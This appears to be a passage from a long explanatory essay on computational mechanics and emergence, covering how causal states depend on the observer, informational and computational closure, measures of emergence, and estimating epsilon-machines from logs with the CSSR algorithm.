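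Aguilar takes a C of 2 bits, together with the other measures, as a sign of patterns that repeat every four spins. C alone would be a poor guide, for the same reason as in the noisy bar code. In the simplest model with no outside field, when the temperature is 100 times the strength of the force between neighbours (in the model's units), each spin matches the one before it only 50.5% of the time. C is still 1 bit, the same as for perfect alternation, but E is only about 0.00007 bits.

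When each spin interacts with others up to three places away, there can be up to eight causal states, one for each block of three spins. Aguilar finds all eight at a moderate temperature in a weak magnetic field, but fewer at a low temperature in a strong field. All eight blocks remain possible at any temperature above zero, so the lower count probably results from Aguilar's decision to ignore arrangements with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

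## Which parts of such a description depend on the observer?

The causal states of a process are unique only once an observer has chosen what to measure and how much error to accept. Nothing about Aguilar's magnets, for example, determined the cutoff that reduced the number of causal states. The observer also needs a type of model for writing down the states and enough computing power to use it. Each of these four things can change the description, so the question in each case is how much of it the system still determines.

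### What the observer measures

Suppose a machine cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, in that order. Ana's instrument shows the exact state. Ben's shows X for a or c, and Y for b or d. Cora's shows P for a or b, and Q for c or d.

| Observer | Record | Causal states | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a b c d a b c d | 4 | 2 bits |
| Ben | X Y X Y X Y X Y | 2 | 1 bit |
| Cora | P P Q Q P P Q Q | 4 | 2 bits |

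All three can predict their own records perfectly. Ben's and Cora's instruments both have only two readings, but Cora needs twice as much memory. A P on her screen can be followed by another P or by a Q, so she also has to remember the previous reading to know which comes next.

In return, Cora can work out the hidden label at every step, because a P that follows a Q means the machine is in a, and a second P means it is in b. Ben can't tell a from c however long he watches.

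There are 15 ways to sort four labels into groups. Putting all four in one group takes no memory and predicts nothing of interest. Ben's grouping takes 1 bit of memory, and the other 13 all take 2. An observer may choose any of the 15, but the choice determines how much memory perfect tracking needs, so nobody can track Cora's grouping perfectly with 1 bit. The memory needed also depends on how often the observer looks. If Ana checks only every second step, she sees two labels alternate and needs 1 bit. If she checks every fourth step, she always sees the same label.

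Statisticians and physicists face the same choice when they argue about entropy. E. T. Jaynes held that entropy measures only what someone doesn't know about a system's molecules. Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore object in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, on this view, an ice cube would melt if someone became ignorant enough of it. But they don't think macro-variables are purely objective either, because then only one level of description would be correct. Yet physicists successfully describe the same fluid by its overall temperature and pressure, and also by its density at each point.

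Shalizi and Moore propose that observers start with whatever they can measure and want to predict. If the present values predict the future less well than the whole history does, the observers split their groups of states until the present values predict it equally well. Many ways of splitting would work, and a full micro-description always would, but there is only one coarsest way, because the causal states are unique. Ben can stop immediately, because he can already predict his next reading from his present one. Cora has to split both her groups and ends up with all four labels.

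Observers sometimes need to merge groups instead. In a nematic liquid crystal, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends. If an instrument recorded which end was pointing up, that part of the reading would be effectively random, and an observer could ignore it and predict just as well. Similarly, if someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, last year's values don't help predict this year's, so all of them belong in one group.

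A new instrument can often replace memory. Physicists can predict a magnet's response to a field using either the history of fields applied to it or the current field and magnetisation. Cora could borrow Ben's instrument, which separates a from b and c from d. An instrument that grouped a with d and b with c would work equally well, because either one gives her exactly the 1 bit she lacks. Shalizi and Moore prove that, in general, observers can choose between different minimal additions to their variables, but all of these additions supply the same amount of missing information.

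Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description by the ratio E/C, which they call predictive efficiency. They call a coarser description emergent when its efficiency is higher than that of the finer one. Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, in which only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict its value a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. Specifying the state of every atom takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of these help to predict the state a nanosecond later. The observer chooses these intervals, and the efficiencies depend heavily on them. The energy's efficiency would be almost 1 at intervals of a nanosecond, while that of the atoms would fall to almost 0 at intervals of a millisecond. The energy description is still more efficient than the atomic one at either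 interval.

Shalizi and Moore conclude that every question put to nature has a definite answer, but that "Nature has no preferred questions". One of the unsolved puzzles they list makes the second claim less certain. Temperature is a good macro-variable for almost everything, including materials with very different molecules, whereas the direction of the rods in a liquid crystal is useless for describing a magnet. They know of no explanation for why temperature is so widely useful, and they don't think the reason is just that people can measure only a few things. Asking about temperature therefore seems better than asking most other questions, and not merely more convenient. Ladyman would count temperature's appearance in so many contexts as evidence that it is real.

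### How much accuracy the observer gives up

Causal states allow no loss of predictive accuracy, but the last small gain in accuracy can require a lot of memory, as in the endless bar code with 49% noise. Most observers would rather accept slightly less accurate predictions and use less memory.

Suppose a trading program either buys or sells every minute. It repeats its last action with probability 0.9 if its last two actions were the same, and with probability 0.8 if they were different. The process has four causal states, one for each possible sequence of the last two actions.

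| What the observer stores | Memory, in bits | Uncertainty about the next action, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the last two actions | 1.503 | 0.497 |
| The last action | 1 | 0.503 |
| Whether the last two actions matched | 0.503 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |

An observer who forgets the older of the two actions saves a third of the memory and forecasts almost as well. Remembering only whether the two actions matched saves more memory but reduces the forecasts to little more than guesses.

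The *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory, turns this trade-off into a dial. The observer sets a price, λ, for each bit of memory and then looks for the memory that maximises

I(memory; future) − λ × I(memory; past).

The first term measures how much information the observer's memory provides about the future, and the second penalizes the information it keeps about the past. If we count only the next action as the future, and consider only the four options in the table, storing both actions is best when the weight on this penalty is below about 0.012. Storing only the last action is best between about 0.012 and 0.497, and storing nothing is best at higher weights.

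The full method covers the whole future and allows memories that record the past with some deliberate randomness, so it gives a smooth curve instead of a few separate points. As the penalty on memory falls towards zero, the groups of histories become the causal states. At higher penalties they are *lossy causal states*, which merge histories with similar as well as identical forecasts. The observer sets the penalty, but the process determines the best memory for that penalty and how much accuracy it loses. Dennett's two gamblers, Jones and Brown, have in effect chosen different penalties.

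Crutchfield (1994) explains in *The Calculi of Emergence* that an observer who minimised only a model's size would end up with an empty model that predicts nothing, while one who minimised only its error would end up with the data itself. Scientists therefore usually minimise the sum of the two. This sum weights a bit of model and a bit of error equally, whereas the bottleneck lets the observer choose how to weight accuracy against memory.

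### Which models the observer can use

An observer needs a language to write a model in before it can measure the model's size. Crutchfield thinks this is the deeper problem, because the length of a description depends on the language. He says that the type of model an observer uses can be "an overwhelming determinant" of which regularities it finds. This is one of his reasons for calling the detection of structure "inherently subjective".

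Crutchfield's main example is the logistic map, a formula that calculates each number in a series from the previous one: x becomes rx(1 − x), where r is a constant. For some values of r, the series settles into a cycle. As r increases, the length of the cycle doubles again and again, until the series stops repeating at about r = 3.57. Crutchfield recorded each number only as a 1 if it was above one half or a 0 if it was below, and tried to build an epsilon-machine from the record.

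The first attempt produced a machine with 47 states. Longer stretches of the record produced machines with more states, and the number kept growing without limit. No machine with a finite number of states can reproduce this record exactly.

Crutchfield then looked for a pattern in how the machines grew and found that two stored strings, A and B, were enough to describe it. A starts as 0 and B as 1. At each round, the new A is two copies of the old B, and the new B is the old B followed by the old A. B goes from 1 to 10, then 1011, then 10111010, doubling in length each time. These two rules replace an infinite list of states, but only for an observer whose models can store and copy strings.

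Crutchfield generalises this into a procedure. An observer begins with the simplest type of model and makes it more accurate as more data come in. If the growing model is about to exceed the observer's memory, the observer looks for regularities among the model's states and uses them to build a more powerful type of model. An observer with unlimited memory would never have to do this, so Crutchfield argues that finite resources drive observers to new types of model. Observers that don't make this change will mistake some of the order around them for noise, though this may do them no harm, as he suggests with the example of houseflies coexisting with humans.

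The observer has more freedom in choosing a type of model than in choosing measurements or accuracy. The system determines whether a given type can describe the record in a finite space, but not which types an observer will think of. Nobody has a complete list of types, and Crutchfield admits that finding a new one always takes some discovery that his procedure can't guarantee. But the observer is free only in how to search, and whether a model is adequate doesn't depend on whether the observer is satisfied with it. Crutchfield's 47-state machine was already inadequate before he found a better one.

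### How much computing the observer has

Kolmogorov complexity ignores the time a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add a time limit. Of all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it.

The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the chosen program. The second term, the *time-bounded entropy*, is whatever still looks random to an observer with that much time. Gładziejewski's count of model plus errors is much the same, but has no time limit.

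An observer with unlimited time could predict noise like that in Dennett's frame F, but an observer with limited time may not be able to. If the noise had come from a cryptographically secure generator, it would be effectively random to any observer with a realistic time limit. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, data from such a generator have nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

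Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later from its current state.

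The three rules gave very different results. Rule 15 produces simple repetition, which the networks learned quickly, so its entropy and epiplexity were both low. The networks could learn nothing from Rule 30, so its entropy was as high as possible and its epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces moving structures similar to gliders. The networks kept improving at it as training continued, and its epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length alone is a poor guide to how much structure a limited observer will find.

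A second experiment used only rule 54 and extended the prediction to 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first produced intermediate rows, in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. With 16 stages, each prediction covered only four steps of the automaton. The networks were 16 to 128 units wide and 1 to 32 layers deep. Finzi and colleagues compared them on a test set of 100 million final-row cells and included the computation used for the intermediate rows.

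At first, more computing made the networks that predicted the final row directly gradually more accurate, and their epiplexity, the measure of structure, rose. Above a certain amount of computing, the 16-stage networks became the better choice, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Using 2, 4 or 8 stages never helped, probably because the overhead of the intermediate rows exceeded the savings.

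Finzi and colleagues think that the 16-stage networks had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. Networks without enough computing for this had to learn shortcuts, such as which moving structures exist and what happens when they collide. A catalogue of shortcuts is longer than the rule but quicker to use. This explanation of the sudden drop is plausible, but the drop is only indirect evidence of what the networks had learned.

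If it is right, an observer with more computing power can find less structure in the same data. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, because an observer can rarely use a short exact rule for natural data, so extra computing usually reveals more structure. Their measurements also don't completely isolate the effect of computing power. Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimated epiplexity from the information that transformers absorbed in training, and a different type of network might have given different figures. The model class and the computing budget are therefore hard to separate in practice, although the definition treats them separately.

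### What the observer already knows

Two observers can have the same instruments and the same computer and still differ in what they know. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, treat an observer as a computer that holds a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms. A system's behaviour is emergent for that observer if

K(behaviour | the observer's theory, observations and calculations) > a fixed margin.

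The observer still lacks information needed to work out the behaviour. The margin allows for observation errors, the choice of programming language and the resources that processing requires.

They illustrate the role of the theory with arithmetic. If the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, are free of contradictions, they can't be used to prove it. A computer that searches for such a proof using only those axioms will run for ever. If the statement "these axioms are free of contradictions" is added as an axiom, the computer finishes at once.

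The same thing can happen with any finite gap in an observer's knowledge. If a behaviour is emergent for one observer because their theory lacks 500 bits, it isn't emergent for a second observer whose theory includes them. Abrahão and Zenil use this argument against the philosopher Mark Bedau, who called a large-scale state weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulating the system. Bedau thought weak emergence didn't depend on what anyone knows. They reply that he is right only if all observers must use the same theory.

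The argument is valid, but it makes emergence disappear too easily. Adding a list of last week's prices to a theory leaves nothing emergent in last week's market, but the list takes up as much space as the missing information and doesn't help with next week's market. Using a table to read a game of chess into a clock is the same trick. An addition is more interesting when it is *short*, removes the emergence and keeps working in new cases. Learning which generator produced the noise in frame F, and its starting value, would be such an addition.

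Abrahão and Zenil also describe mathematical models that produce new information so quickly that every observer's theory eventually falls short, however much the observer knew at the start. They call this asymptotically observer-independent emergence. Their results apply to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and they leave open whether similar results hold for random processes.

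### Is "relative to an observer" the same as "subjective"?

Something is subjective, in the sense that worries people, if an observer's opinion makes it true. We can test for this by giving two observers the same instrument, tolerance for error, models, computing power and background knowledge, but different opinions. Suppose Cora has a twin who is convinced that remembering the last reading is enough. The twin will still get half the predictions wrong, because the memory required depends on which instrument Cora uses, but not on what anyone thinks.

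By this standard, Crutchfield shows that structure is relative to an observer, and "subjective" is too strong a word. One of his examples supports the weaker reading. Chemists at first refused to believe in the patterns of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture that can form spiral waves. He points out that the experiments did not behave differently once scientists came to appreciate those patterns.

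The observer still chooses the question, including how much accuracy is worth the resources it requires. Like "How fast is this train moving?", the question "How much structure does this machine have?" is incomplete until someone says what the measurement is relative to.

Dennett, Ladyman and Ross, and Crutchfield could all accept this much, but they give the observer different amounts of influence.

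| | Dennett | Ladyman and Ross | Crutchfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Creatures with different senses notice different patterns in the same data | Any measurement that physics allows | The observer's own instrument, which helps to define the process |
| Accuracy | Observers choose, and two choices can be equally good | At first, complete reconstruction; Ladyman now accepts approximate patterns | Observers balance the size of a model against its error |
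| Types of model | Any system of description that can cover every possible case | Any that a physically possible device could use | Those the observer has or manages to invent |
| Computing power | Affects which patterns are worth using, but not which are real | Only the limits set by physics | Affects what the observer finds ordered or random |

The differences between these accounts hardly matter in the four-label example. Ben's alternation and Ana's cycle would both be real patterns for Dennett, because each takes fewer bits to state than a long record. Ladyman and Ross could also accept both. Ana's cycle implies Ben's alternation, but it isn't simpler, so it doesn't make the alternation redundant. For Crutchfield, Ana and Ben are observing two different processes, each with its own epsilon-machine.

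Dennett and Crutchfield differ more over the moving structures of rule 54. Dennett can say that these structures are real for every observer, even one whose computer is fast enough to do without them, because he never required a pattern to be the best one available. Crutchfield would presumably say that they are part of the best model only for an observer with little computing power.

Ladyman and Ross's answer depends on what they mean by a "simpler" pattern. If a simpler pattern is one with a shorter program, the 8-bit rule makes the moving structures redundant, since a physically possible device can use it to calculate every later row from the first. If running time counts too, as it does in logical depth, the structures can still count as real because they save steps. The second reading fits better with their view that the special sciences discover real things, because on the first, a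 short enough law of physics might make everything else redundant. But on the second reading, what exists depends partly on how much computation is needed, even if it doesn't depend on any particular person's computer.

Ladyman and Ross remove actual observers from the definition, which makes sense for fluids and stars because they behave the same way whatever anybody can calculate. It is less helpful when the observers are part of the system. Crutchfield calls it *intrinsic emergence* when a system uses its own patterns, and his example is a market whose traders act on the prices they collectively produce. Traders who can detect a trend will trade on it and may change it, but they will not react to a trend that only a physically possible device could detect, even though it may be just as real. Predicting such a market therefore requires knowing what the traders can measure and compute.

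## When can the higher level be predicted without tracking the parts?

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore propose that a coarser level is emergent if its predictive efficiency, E/C, is higher than the finer level's.

A device with two independent components illustrates the test. One is a clock that alternates between tick and tock, and the other is a switch that keeps its position with probability 0.6 at each step. Tracking the clock takes 1 bit of memory, all of which helps with prediction. Tracking the switch also takes 1 bit, but only about 0.03 bits of it help. For the whole device, C is 2 bits and E is about 1.03 bits, so the ratio E/C is about 0.51. If an observer ignores the switch, the ratio rises to 1, so by this test the clock emerges from the device. If the observer ignores the clock instead, the ratio falls to about 0.03, a drop that Crutchfield named *submergence*.

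Both observers can ignore the other component because the two components never interact. The test therefore measures how worthwhile a level is to track, not whether someone can predict it without tracking anything else. Seeing the parts may make a macro-variable easier to predict, even if its present value predicts its future as well as its whole past does.

### One condition, two types

Suppose a program is either trading (condition A) or paused (condition B). Every minute, each trading program is assigned to one of two servers with equal probability, whatever its previous state. The server determines whether the program is type a1 or type a2. An observer records only the condition.

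If both types pause with probability 0.2, the observer loses nothing by ignoring the type, and the macro-variable has closure.

Now suppose that a1 programs pause with probability 0.1 and a2 programs with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.2, so the observer's record has the same statistics as before and doesn't reveal the difference between the types. But someone who also knows the type can predict better. Without the type, the uncertainty about the next condition is H(0.2) = 0.722 bits. With it, the uncertainty is the average of H(0.1) = 0.469 and H(0.3) = 0.881, which is 0.675 bits. Knowing the type reduces the uncertainty by about 0.047 bits for each step that starts in A. A longer memory can't make up the difference, because the type has just been picked at random and past conditions carry no information about it.

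### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues use software as their model of a self-contained level. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. Rosas and colleagues make this idea precise in three ways.

The kind of closure discussed so far is called *informational closure*. With X for the parts and Z for the macro-variable, it holds when I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0 for futures of every length.

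*Causal closure* requires the macro-variable's epsilon-machine to match its *υ-machine* (upsilon, for "underlying"). The epsilon-machine groups the macro-variable's past values into causal states, while the υ-machine groups full histories of the parts. Two histories belong to the same state of the υ-machine if they give the same probabilities for the macro-variable's future, even if they give different probabilities for the future of the parts. When both types of program pause at the same rate, the υ-machine has two states, A and B, just like the epsilon-machine. When the rates differ, it has three states, a1, a2 and B, so causal closure fails.

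*Computational closure* holds if merging states of the parts' epsilon-machine produces the macro-variable's epsilon-machine. Someone who has a theory of the parts can then simplify it into a theory of the macro-variable without starting again from the data.

Coarse-graining can easily destroy this last property. Suppose a process moves from a or b to any of the states a, b and c with equal probability, but from c it moves to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in c. To predict the process, an observer only needs to know whether it is in c. Suppose also that an instrument shows A for a, and B for b or c. The longer a run of Bs lasts, the more likely it is that the process is in c. The chance that the next reading is A is 22% after one B and 15% after two, and it keeps falling. An observer using this instrument has to count the Bs since the last A, so the coarse-grained record has infinitely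 many causal states, although the process itself has only two.

### How the closures are related

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The υ-machine holds all the information that the parts' past gives about the macro-variable's future, and the epsilon-machine holds all that the macro-variable's own past gives. If the two amounts are equal, the epsilon-machine predicts as well as anything based on the parts could, so it must make every distinction that the υ-machine makes. It can't make any others, because it is the smallest of the best predictors that use only the macro-variable's past.

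This result is useful because the two properties sound different. Informational closure concerns prediction, whereas causal closure is meant to guarantee that anyone who wants to steer the macro-variable can ignore the details below it. An operator who starts 1,000 programs in condition A would expect about 200 to pause in the next minute. If the two types pause at different rates and all 1,000 are on the a1 server, only about 100 will. If the rates are equal, the server makes no difference. As with causal states, the guarantee holds only if the record of the parts includes everything that affects them.

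A second theorem is that informational closure implies computational closure for macro-variables that an observer can calculate from the present state of the parts. The causal states of the parts give probabilities for everything the parts will do, and therefore for anything calculated from what they do. Merging some of those states always produces the υ-machine, which under informational closure is the same as the macro-variable's own epsilon-machine. The theorem doesn't extend to every macro-variable that uses past states. For example, a display that shows a process one step late can have informational closure without computational closure.

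The converse is false, as the programs with unequal rates show. Their record has the causal states A and B, and merging a1 with a2 produces those states, but the type still helps with prediction. Rosas and colleagues give a more extreme example. A process with four states moves from 1 or 3 to either 1 or 2, and from 2 or 4 to either 3 or 4, with equal probability each time. An instrument shows A for 1 or 2, and B for 3 or 4. If the process starts in a random state, the readings look like tosses of a fair coin, and the epsilon-machine has a single state. The record has computational closure, but someone who knows the current state can predict the next reading with certainty, which is a gain of one bit per step over predicting from the record alone.

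A third theorem connects closure to an older idea, *lumpability*. A Markov process is lumpable if merging some of its states preserves the Markov property. It is *strongly* lumpable if this is true for all starting probabilities, and *weakly* lumpable if it is true for at least one set of them. The test for strong lumpability is whether all the states within each merged group have the same probability of moving to any given group. Types a1 and a2 pass if both pause with probability 0.2, and fail if the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3.

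Rosas and colleagues apply lumpability to causal states, which have the Markov property even when the original process doesn't. Under some technical conditions, strongly lumpable causal states correspond to informational closure and weakly lumpable ones to computational closure. Computational closure can therefore depend on the process having settled into its usual statistics, which makes it more fragile. Researchers can also use this link to look for closed levels with existing algorithms for finding lumpable groups. They will probably find few, since most ways of merging states destroy the Markov property.

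Lumping the raw states instead would give the wrong answer for Cora, who needs her last two readings of the four-state machine to predict the next one. The raw states are not lumpable into her two possible readings, but her record still has informational closure, because closure allows predictions to use earlier readings as well as the current one.

Symmetry is one source of closure. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) develops this connection, using informational closure to define emergent levels. If both types of program pause at the same rate, swapping the labels a1 and a2 changes none of the probabilities. An observer who wants to predict only the condition can then ignore the labels.

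### Levels within levels

The number of possible coarse-grainings grows quickly, from 15 for a system with four states to about 116,000 for one with ten. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed ones form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two levels have a nearest common level above them and another below.

A walker on a network shows how closed macro-variables can be nested. The walker usually moves within a tightly connected community and occasionally jumps to another. The chance of ending up in a particular community depends on the walker's current community but not on the exact node, so the community is a closed macro-variable, which an observer can predict without knowing the node. If there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the size of the current community is also closed. Communities of the same size are interchangeable, so an observer can predict the size without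 knowing which community the walker is in.

Counting closed levels can exaggerate how much organisation a system has. A stream of pure noise is closed because nothing predicts it, and if a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy is a closed level. Rosas and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the levels' epsilon-machines. The noise has a trivial machine with only one causal state, and the two copies have identical machines.

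### Headcounts and memories

One of their case studies is an agent-based model of refugee movements. At each step, every agent leaves its location with a probability that depends on that location, then moves to a neighbouring one with a probability that depends on the destination and the route. Aid workers using such a model want to know how many people each camp will have to house, so the natural macro-variable is the list of headcounts.

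Earlier work had shown that the list of headcounts at each location is lumpable under certain conditions. Rosas and colleagues infer that it then has informational and computational closure. With 10,000 agents and 20 locations, a programmer can simulate 20 headcounts instead of 10,000 individual journeys and get exactly the right probabilities. The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of locations.

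This proof applies to a model in which agents differ only in location. If some residents of a real camp had relatives across the border and were three times as likely to leave, a forecaster would need to know how many of those residents remained, as well as the total headcount. The headcount alone would lack closure, though separate counts for each kind of resident might have it.

Another case study is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and the patterns that the network has stored determine the strengths of the connections. Rosas and colleagues describe the network by its *overlap* with each stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and about 0 for an unrelated state. Substituting the formula for the connections into the formula for a neuron's input gives

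input to neuron j = Σ (value of neuron j in pattern μ) × (overlap with pattern μ),

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. The current state of the network appears only through the overlaps. If a network of 1,000 neurons has stored five patterns, five overlaps therefore predict the future overlaps as well as a record of all 1,000 neurons does.

Rosas and colleagues conclude that the network retrieves memories at the level of patterns, independently of the details of individual neurons. This is correct for their model, but the closure follows from the way the model's designers defined the connections. Calculating the overlaps also requires knowing the stored patterns, so an observer with only a recording of the neurons would have to find those five patterns first.

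### Nearly closed macro-variables

Exact closure is too strict a standard for most systems. A macro-variable has *approximate closure* if ignoring the parts worsens predictions of it by no more than the observer will tolerate. An observer who tolerates a loss of 0.05 bits per step can treat the programs with unequal rates as closed, but one who tolerates only 0.01 bits cannot.

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, measure the loss as a *transfer entropy*, the reduction in uncertainty about a macro-variable's next value when an observer who knows its past also learns the past of the parts. A macro-variable is dynamically independent, or essentially informationally closed, when this transfer entropy is zero. They show that linear systems with more than one step of memory usually have no exactly independent linear macro-variables, so they look for the ones with the smallest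 loss at each scale.

A test of the search used a simulated system of nine variables, built to have exactly independent macro-variables only at two and six dimensions. The search found both, as well as a nearly independent five-dimensional one that a test for exact closure would have rejected. Many of the 100 searches at each scale stopped at worse solutions, so a search can miss the best macro-variable even in a small system whose rules are known.

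How much an observer loses also depends on what they want to predict. Suppose 1,000 programs are trading and the two types pause at different rates. Knowing every program's type gives an observer about 47 bits of information about which programs will pause, but only about 0.047 bits in total about how many will. It reduces the standard deviation of the forecast number of pauses only from 12.6 to 12.2, while recording the types would take 1,000 bits. The headcount is therefore a much better macro-variable than the small loss per program suggests.

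But this assumes that the types are mixed at random. If all 1,000 programs are on the a1 server, a forecast of 200 pauses is wrong by about 100, and an average over typical conditions doesn't reveal that risk. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) measures closure error by comparing two ways to make the same forecast: letting the parts evolve and then coarse-graining the result, or coarse-graining first and then applying the higher-level rule. For a program of type a1, the first method gives a 10% chance of a pause and the second gives 20%. An observer who mainly wants to avoid large errors should check the largest such gap as well as the average loss.

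### Where measures of emergence disagree

Hoel's *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) starts from causes instead of predictions. His earlier theory called a higher level causally emergent if it had more *effective information* than the level below. Effective information is the mutual information between a system's state and its next state, calculated as if someone set the system to each of its possible states equally often.

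Effective information increases when causes have more certain effects and when different causes have different effects, but it also increases with the number of states, which can hide an improvement at a higher level. For example, suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads to any member of its own group with equal probability. Effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two groups, so there is no emergence under the earlier theory. In the 2025 revision, Hoel removes the effect of size by dividing by the logarithm of the number of states, which gives a score of 1/3 for the eight states and 1 for the two groups. He also adds up the gains along a series of increasingly coarse levels, instead of picking a single best level as in the earlier theory.

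The trading programs show how far the measures can diverge. In this table, paused programs restart with probability 0.2, and each arrow points from the value for the parts (a1, a2 and B) to that for the macro-variable (A and B).

| Measure | Both types pause with probability 0.2 | Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, averaged over all steps | 0 | 0.023 bits |
| Predictive efficiency, E/C | 0.278 → 0.278 | 0.201 → 0.278 |
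| Effective information | 0.249 → 0.278 bits | 0.280 → 0.278 bits |
| Hoel's revised score | 0.157 → 0.278 | 0.177 → 0.278 |

With equal rates, the macro-variable is exactly closed but gains nothing in predictive efficiency, because the causal states of the parts already ignore the type. With unequal rates, it isn't closed, but its predictive efficiency rises, because tracking the type takes an extra half a bit of memory and adds little to the forecast. Effective information rises in the first case and falls slightly in the second, while Hoel's revised score rises in both. (Hoel first discards coarse-grainings that don't match the behaviour of the parts, and a strict check might exclude the programs with unequal rates.)

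These results are all valid because the measures test different things. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) shows this by putting several theories, including computational mechanics, into one mathematical framework. Each theory needs a coarse-graining, a rule for how the higher level changes, and exact or approximate closure between the levels. The theories differ in how they construct the coarse-graining and which quantity they evaluate.

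Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, classify emergence without scoring it. Their basic requirement is that the two routes to a forecast, evolving first or coarse-graining first, lead to the same result, at least approximately. They regard this as the essence of a real pattern in Dennett's sense, since throwing away information about the parts usually ruins prediction. They then distinguish four types:

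- Type 0 requires only that the two routes agree, whether or not the system has parts.
- In type 1, each higher-level object consists of a particular local group of parts, as a volume of fluid consists of molecules.
- In type 2, the higher level includes things that no local group of parts makes up, such as a treaty between countries.
- In type 3, the higher level has features that the state of the parts doesn't determine.

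The last type falls outside the other theories discussed here, which all calculate the macro-variable from the parts.

Carroll and Parola also divide type 1 by the length of the coarse-graining rule. A short formula is enough to calculate a fluid's density from its molecules, but they think that defining a glider in the Game of Life requires nearly a full list of the cell patterns that count as one. They associate long rules with surprising emergence, whereas Tyler Millhouse treats a long interpretation as a sign that a pattern is less real. These views are compatible if surprise depends on people's expectations, but they would rank the same patterns in opposite orders.

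### Is closure enough for emergence?

Anil Seth, who worked on both dynamical independence and the three closures, told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description doesn't by itself define an emergent phenomenon. He also wanted an account of how the levels are related, which computational closure is meant to provide. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) objects that it isn't clear how the closures relate to novelty, which many people consider the point of emergence. Carroll and Parola would reply that novelty is too subjective to define emergence.

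Hoel objects that closure identifies valid descriptions of a system but doesn't show that the higher level contributes anything causal. He changes his eight-state system step by step until each state is always followed by itself. The two groups are still perfectly closed, since a system in one group never leaves it. But each of the eight states now has a certain and distinct effect, so grouping them no longer improves the score.

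That criticism is fair against anyone who treats closure as proof of extra causal power. It matters less to a forecaster, who can still predict the group with 1 bit of memory instead of the 3 bits needed to track the state. Hoel also acknowledges that, by his own standard, causal emergence disappears whenever every state of the parts has exactly one effect and no two states share an effect. The molecules of a gas meet that condition in classical mechanics, so temperature and pressure would add no causal power in a classical world. Hoel replies that few causal models in science meet the condition. But people predict gases successfully without tracking the molecules, and their success doesn't seem to depend on whether the molecules behave randomly.

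## How are causal states estimated from recorded behaviour?

The results about causal states assume that the observer knows the probabilities of a process exactly, but someone with a log of AI agents' behaviour has only counts of what followed each history. These counts will rarely be identical for two histories from the same causal state, so the observer needs a rule for deciding which differences indicate different causal states.

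Shalizi and Shalizi's *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* presents an algorithm for estimating causal states from recorded behaviour, called *causal-state splitting reconstruction* (CSSR). The algorithm starts by treating events as independent and adds a state only when a statistical test shows that the existing states aren't enough.

### From a log to an epsilon-machine

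Suppose a coding agent submits changes to a program and a reviewing agent accepts or rejects them. The reviewer accepts half of all first submissions at random and always accepts a resubmission. The observer doesn't know these rules and has only the log.

The observer first chooses which events to record and gives each a symbol from a small alphabet, here S for a submission, A for an acceptance and R for a rejection. If timing matters, the symbols can also encode it. For example, *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* sorts the waiting times between flashes into bins such as "short" and "long".

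The alphabet limits what the algorithm can find. If the observer recorded acceptances and rejections as a single event, "reviewed", the log would alternate between submissions and reviews, and no algorithm could learn from it that resubmissions always succeed.

In a log of 6,000 events, about 3,000 are S, 2,000 are A and 1,000 are R. CSSR then works as follows:

1. It puts all histories into one group, as if the past made no difference.
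2. It looks at the last event. S always comes after A, but makes up only half of the whole log, so the test rejects equality and A gets a new group. S always comes after R too, so R joins A's group. After S, the next event is A about 67% of the time and R about 33%, so S gets a group of its own.
3. It looks at the last two events. After AS (a first submission), the reviewer accepts about half the time. After RS (a resubmission), the reviewer always accepts. Both differ from 67%, so each gets a new group. Longer histories lead to no more splits.
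4. It makes the transitions consistent. A and R share a group, but when an S arrives, histories ending in A move to the group for AS and those ending in R move to the group for RS. CSSR therefore splits A from R.

The algorithm also discards the group for S alone, which is useful only to someone who has just started watching. Four causal states remain.

| History ends in | Share of the time | Next event |
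|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | S |
| AS | 1/3 | A or R, equally likely |
| R | 1/6 | S |
| RS | 1/6 | A |

The statistical complexity, C, is about 1.92 bits, and the entropy rate, h, is about 0.33 bits per event.

Steps 2 and 3 test only the next event, but step 4 makes the machine unifilar, so an observer can use it to predict the whole future one event at a time.

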